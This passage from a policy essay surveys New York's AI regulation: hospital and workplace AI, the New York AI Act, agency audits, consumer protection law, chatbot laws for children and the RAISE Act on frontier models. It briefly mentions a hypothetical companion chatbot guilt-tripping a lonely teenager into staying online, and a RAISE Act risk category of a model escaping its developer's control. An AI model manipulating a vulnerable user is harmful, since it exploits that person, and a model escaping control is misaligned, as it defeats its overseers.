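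Odetty Tineo of DC 37, a union of 150,000 workers in New York City, told the New York State Senate that hospitals were placing AI systems in patient rooms to give medical advice and time staff movements. Erin Dupree of the Greater New York Hospital Association described a more popular use of AI, "ambient listening", in which software transcribes a consultation and the clinician reviews and edits the notes. This can let a doctor pay attention to the patient instead of a keyboard. But a therapist's notes are especially sensitive, and Dupree's association says outside vendors are not subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, in the same way as hospitals.

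Speakers at the symposium wanted humans to hold ultimate responsibility and to decide when to trust or challenge an AI tool. This gives patients someone to hold to account, but human approval alone may not prevent a mistake. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told the Senate about a woman in serious pain whose opioid prescription was stopped after a database called NarxCare flagged her as a high addiction risk. The database had mistaken her dog's medicines, which were listed under her name, for her own. Her doctor then stopped treating her. Although a human was in charge, the patient did not know about the score and could not correct it.

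Too many warnings can also wear down the people who must check them. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America cited a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that missed 67% of cases and still produced enough alerts to tire staff. People with final responsibility therefore need practical support, including time to review a case and authority to disagree. Dupree proposed a rule for health insurance that would require a qualified clinician to make every denial of care and to document whether they reviewed the patient's record and how long they spent on it.

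### Fairer data or more private data?

Privacy can conflict with fairness. Personalised treatment may work less well for minority groups that are missing from clinical data. Werner reports that symposium participants called for "data democratization", or wider access to data, while recognising that this raises privacy concerns.

Wider access to patient records would let more researchers find gaps in the data and train tools on more representative records. But people in small groups are the easiest to identify. If a clinic has only one patient of a particular ethnicity, age and diagnosis, removing the patient's name may not hide their identity. The groups with the most to gain from sharing data may therefore face the greatest risk from it. Bias audits involve a similar trade-off, because discrimination is harder to measure when applicants keep their race or sex private.

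Giving approved researchers supervised access to records is safer than publishing them, though patients must still trust whoever controls that access. Developers can also train models on artificial records, but speakers warned that relying on them too heavily could cause model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated data become less accurate and reliable over time.

### The New York AI Act

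State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act would extend rules on bias well beyond hiring. It covers "high-risk" AI that affects important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. Companies would need independent audits, and people would get advance notice, a chance to opt out, and human review on appeal. Both the Attorney General and private individuals could sue. On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez chaired a hearing on the bill with 20 witnesses. The New York State Senate report on the hearing, written by her office, is detailed but plainly favours the bill.

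Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America said that call centres use AI to analyse workers' tone, and that GPS systems can flag technicians who stop to use a bathroom. Tineo, also a labour representative, described a tool that the city's child welfare agency uses to choose families for investigation. According to an audit she cited, the tool relied on data more than a decade old and on factors that stood in for race. Caseworkers had no formal way to resolve a disagreement with its results. Both unions wanted employers to disclose new tools, and Tineo also wanted them to bargain with unions before introducing the tools in high-risk settings.

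Industry witnesses accepted the goal of preventing discrimination but opposed the bill's methods. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 technology companies, said there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, so companies might choose auditors who gave favourable results. Industry groups also feared the combination of private lawsuits and a rebuttable presumption of liability, under which a company would have to disprove its responsibility. Peña said this would push companies to settle before anyone had established what the law required. Another objection was that hospitals would find it hard to give the five days' notice the bill called for, because AI tools are already part of everyday care.

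One of these opponents, Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, did support mandatory impact assessments for high-risk uses, as long as companies could do them internally.

Danny Manimbo of the auditing firm Schellman replied that auditors already certify companies under an international standard, ISO 42001, for $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year. Schellman sells these audits, and the standard examines how a company manages AI, not whether a tool's outputs are fair. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who supported the bill, agreed with industry that no existing framework provided a reliable way to pass or fail an algorithm, and proposed that New York write its own standard. That would answer the industry's best argument against audits, and the weaknesses of Local Law 144 show why such a standard matters.

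Consumer advocates put more weight on notice. Williams argued that people cannot use their existing rights if they don't know that AI affected a decision. Winters wanted each opt-out notice to include the findings of the company's risk report, so that people could make an informed choice.

The bill has not become law. The Senate passed it in June 2025, but it died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. BillTrack50 lists an amended text dated 29 May 2026. The Senate sent the bill to the Assembly again on 3 June, but FastDemocracy showed no Assembly passage as of late July, after the regular session had ended. City & State (2026) reported that both chambers approved a narrower bill, by Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores, on chatbot features that could harm children.

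### The state's own AI tools

New York also has trouble overseeing the AI that its own agencies use. In 2025 State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that the state had no inventory of its AI systems. Its eight-page AI policy contained only two sentences on managing bias.

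The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, but its contract with the vendor did not address bias that could lead to unfair investigations. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office disagreed. None of the four agencies had regularly checked whether its systems were accurate and unbiased. The audit found that these safeguards were missing but did not establish that the tools discriminated.

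DiNapoli made seven recommendations and planned to propose a law requiring independent audits, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). The motor vehicles department disputed some findings but agreed to make changes. The technology office said its new chief AI officer was already working to strengthen governance and training.

New York City has a similar problem. City & State (2026) reported in August on a follow-up audit in which the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

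## Existing law, new law and the office's enforcement priorities

Some of the remedies speakers discussed at the symposium need no new legislation. Laws on discrimination, privacy, data security, fraud and deception already apply to a company, whether a person or software does the work. Speakers also discussed telling people when they are dealing with AI and how it uses their data, labelling and auditing AI, and educating the public. New York has since put several of these ideas into law and widened its main consumer protection statute, though no public account shows that the symposium caused these changes.

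### How consumer protection law reaches an AI product

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law prohibits deceptive business practices. The state's highest court held in 1995 that conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The Attorney General does not have to prove intent to deceive, which makes Section 349 easier to use than fraud law against AI products. The law firm Benesch explains that state attorneys general can use such laws against misleading AI output without waiting for new legislation.

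A company might sell the public an AI symptom checker and advertise that it almost never makes mistakes. If tests show that it often does, the office can sue over the advertisement without having to explain how the model works. Texas brought a similar case against a Dallas company that supplied generative AI to hospitals. Byte Back (2024), a legal blog, reported that the Texas Attorney General accused the company of making false and misleading statements about its products' safety. The two sides settled in September 2024, six weeks after New York published its symposium report.

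A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline is a harder case, because the company may have warned users that its chatbot makes mistakes, and one wrong answer is hardly a business practice. The office would have a stronger claim if the company had promoted the chatbot as a reliable source of voting information.

### The ban on unfair and abusive practices

Until 2026, Section 349 prohibited deception but not unfairness, so a company could exploit its customers as long as it did not mislead them. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026) describes the old statute as one of the narrower state consumer laws in the country. James proposed the reform, the FAIR Business Practices Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. It took effect on 17 February 2026, according to *Businesses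 Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026).

James's office said the act would help protect people from unfair treatment by student lenders, car dealers, nursing homes, debt collectors and health care companies, according to Mondaq's *State AG News* (2025). The act also covers AI products, though these examples did not include AI. Lent and colleagues advise companies to review how they use AI and algorithms.

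Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) sets out the new definitions. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury.
2. The person could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company.

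A companion chatbot might tell every user it is software but make a lonely teenager feel guilty for logging off. The company would not have lied, so a deception claim would probably fail. To prove unfairness, the office would first need evidence of substantial injury, such as worsening depression. The company would argue that the teenager could have closed the app, and the office would reply that the company designed the messages to make that difficult. The company might then argue that many users find the chatbot comforting, but that defence is weak if the chatbot could comfort them as well without the guilt.

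Only the Attorney General can use these new powers. Crowell & Moring's *Raising the Bar* (2025) and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor explain that private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception, so the teenager's family would depend on the office to bring an unfairness case. Gibson Dunn, however, writes that the act lets consumers sue for their losses. The office can seek up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the victim is a senior citizen.

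### Disclosure, labels, audits and education

New York's 2025 budget made disclosure a legal duty for companion chatbots. Since 5 November 2025, operators have had to remind users regularly that they are talking to AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Operators must also detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct the user to crisis services. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who supported the measures, told the public broadcaster WSKG (2025) that not every company had been diligent about adding guardrails.

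A second law, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Kelley Drye (2025).

Disclosure costs little and leaves the choice to the customer, so it works best when the customer has a good alternative. A shopper who learns that a price is personalised can try another shop. Someone in a crisis may know that a chatbot is software and still follow its advice, so there is good reason to require crisis protocols as well. Labels on AI-generated content are also limited because scammers won't add them, even though honest advertisers will.

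Audits examine the product itself, so they don't rely on users to protect themselves. New York City's hiring audits show how little audits can achieve without a minimum standard or reliable enforcement. California is trying audits for chatbots under a law its governor signed in September 2026, which requires developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

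James's office could provide public education faster than any other remedy, and in 2024 it issued its election guide and its warnings about chatbots and investment scams. Such advice needs no legislation, but it reaches only the people who read it and does not change the product.

### One AI law or many regulators?

Some speakers wanted one comprehensive law like the European Union's AI Act, which bases its rules on the level of risk and, according to CoinGeek, has a central agency to oversee them. Others thought this model unsuitable for the United States and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors. States were already facing this choice. In May 2024, between the symposium and the report, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. A similar bill in Connecticut failed after the governor threatened to veto it.

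CoinGeek does not give the speakers' reasons, but a good argument for a central agency is that some products, such as companion chatbots, have no obvious regulator. Other products, such as general-purpose models, may draft loan letters, summarise medical notes and screen job applicants, so the agencies that oversee banks, hospitals and employers would each have to study them. Few governments have enough experts for that. In a November 2026 report on how states oversee AI, 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

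The argument for separate regulators is that AI's dangers depend on how it is used. An error rate that is tolerable in restaurant recommendations could kill patients in a hospital. Health regulators are better placed to judge that risk and already have inspection powers. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which oversees banks and insurers, is a recent example of a regulator examining AI in its own sector. *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 DFS asked for information about AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks for customers with little human involvement. A new AI agency would first have to learn how banks handle mistaken payments.

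New York has combined the two approaches. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) found that lawmakers had shifted that year from regulating AI developers to regulating particular uses, including companion chatbots and personalised pricing. But the state's RAISE Act regulates developers and creates a specialist AI office inside DFS. This division is sensible if the most severe risks come from the model itself and most everyday harms come from how a business uses it. Section 349 is broader and may fill some of the gaps between the specific laws.

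### From monitoring to enforcement

James's office did not choose between these models in its 2024 report. It planned to keep learning and to monitor frameworks such as the EU AI Act "to inform future legislative and regulatory proposals".

These are commitments to study the subject, whereas an enforcement priority would identify a practice or industry to pursue, and ideally a case or a deadline. Werner writes that the office later opened investigations into deepfakes in political advertisements, but he names no target, and Gibson Dunn's survey of the office's notable actions in 2025 does not include these investigations.

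The office's current priorities are much clearer. On 17 November 2026, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit in her office. According to StateScoop, it will focus on consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, and lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also help enforce laws on chatbots and harmful intimate images, give other investigators technical help, and develop policy proposals. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit. It was still hiring when James announced it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

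Privacy and deceptive content were concerns at the symposium and remain priorities. Children's use of chatbots and the most severe risks from advanced models are much more prominent now than in accounts of the 2024 discussion. Algorithmic bias in hiring has become less prominent and is not one of the unit's four stated areas, although other parts of the office can still bring discrimination cases.

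The office has also begun seeking evidence from workers at AI companies. In September 2026 it urged them to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Their reports could be valuable because outsiders rarely see how a company tests a model before release.

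### What the RAISE Act requires

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

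The act covers "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text published by the New York State Senate divides the main duties as follows:

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
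| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | All frontier developers |
| Register with the state and help pay for oversight | Large developers only |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers only |
| Provide summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers only |

The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer need not report a theft that has hurt nobody, even if the thieves could misuse the model later.

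The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could therefore cost up to $7 million, or 1.4% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. For the biggest developers, damage to their reputations may matter more than the penalties.

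These penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. The Attorney General might still be able to use section 63(12) of the Executive Law against repeated failures to report, because the RAISE Act leaves other legal remedies in place. The act gives private individuals no right to sue.

DFS runs the system through a new office called DIGIT, which opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. DIGIT receives incident reports, can write further rules, and can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register. It must also consider passing the reports to the Attorney General. The ASSET Unit may depend heavily on DIGIT passing them on, since developers send their reports to DIGIT.

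### Objections to the RAISE Act

Hochul objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. These changes brought the act closer to California's frontier AI law, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that other provisions still differ markedly.

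The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, written before the amendments, argued that the bill gave too much authority to the Attorney General and state agencies at the legislature's expense. The final act provides some checks, since the Attorney General has to go to court to win a penalty and DIGIT must report to legislative leaders every year from January 2028. The objection still has some force, though, because DIGIT can consider extra reporting requirements without a new vote.

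Another complaint is that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, and it keeps details of a weakness away from hackers. But DIGIT's annual report will include incident information only in anonymous, combined form, so the public may never learn which company had a serious incident.

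DIGIT may share confidential reports with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help regulators compare incidents, but the public would not learn any more.

### Chatbots and children

Hochul signed a separate law on children's use of chatbots on 28 October 2026. It bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human, flatter a child, encourage secrecy or promote self-harm. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Users cannot sue under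 the law.

Accounts differ on when the law takes effect. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027, as does Levy and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The later *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* says the ASSET Unit will enforce the protections from June 2027. Hochul may have agreed on a later date with legislators when she signed the bill, as she did with the RAISE Act.

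A company that wants to offer these features to adults must first check that they are not children. This can require adults to give up personal information to use a chatbot. The law requires companies to offer more than one method, at least one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check and may not use it for anything else. These rules reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, because a user has no easy way to confirm that a company has deleted a face scan. Without age checks, however, a child could get access to these features by claiming to be an adult.

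### Federal efforts to override state law

President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, though StateScoop describes this one as a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The immediate threat to states that did not comply was the loss of federal broadband funding, as GovTech reported.

Congress could go further by passing a law that overrides, or "preempts", state rules. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft in November 2026, would do this and authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

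Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same product nationwide and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. State officials reply that Congress has done little to regulate AI, so overriding state laws now could leave people with few protections. James joined a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general against an earlier federal proposal. Kelley Drye counted 40 attorneys general who signed a letter against one such proposal in May 2025 and 36 on another later that year.

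The strength of the case for preemption depends on what would replace the state laws. A federal standard as strict as New York's would spare companies duplicate work with little harm to the public. The RAISE Act already allows for this in one area, incident reporting. DIGIT can let developers meet that duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, as long as they send New York a copy of each report.

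### Has the office won an AI case?

Public accounts up to early December 2026 show no judgment or settlement won by James's office in a generative AI case. Gibson Dunn's survey of 2025 lists settlements over data breaches and one with a social networking app for high school students, but none about a generative AI product. The survey covers only notable cases, and investigations often stay private, so the office may have done unreported work.

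The office has taken several steps short of a lawsuit. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reported that in December 2025 James backed a letter from 42 attorneys general warning AI companies that failing to add safeguards "may violate our respective laws". BABL AI, which sells AI audits, quoted James as saying that companies must do more to stop chatbots from exploiting children. In January 2026, Axios' *Spotlight on New York* reported that James was investigating whether the grocery delivery company Instacart charged shoppers significantly different prices for the same product. That investigation concerns pricing algorithms rather than generative AI.

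Other states have moved faster. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 without New York, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. That same week, *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) described a filing in which James and other attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to attach child safety and privacy conditions to any sale of the chatbot company. They feared that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings.
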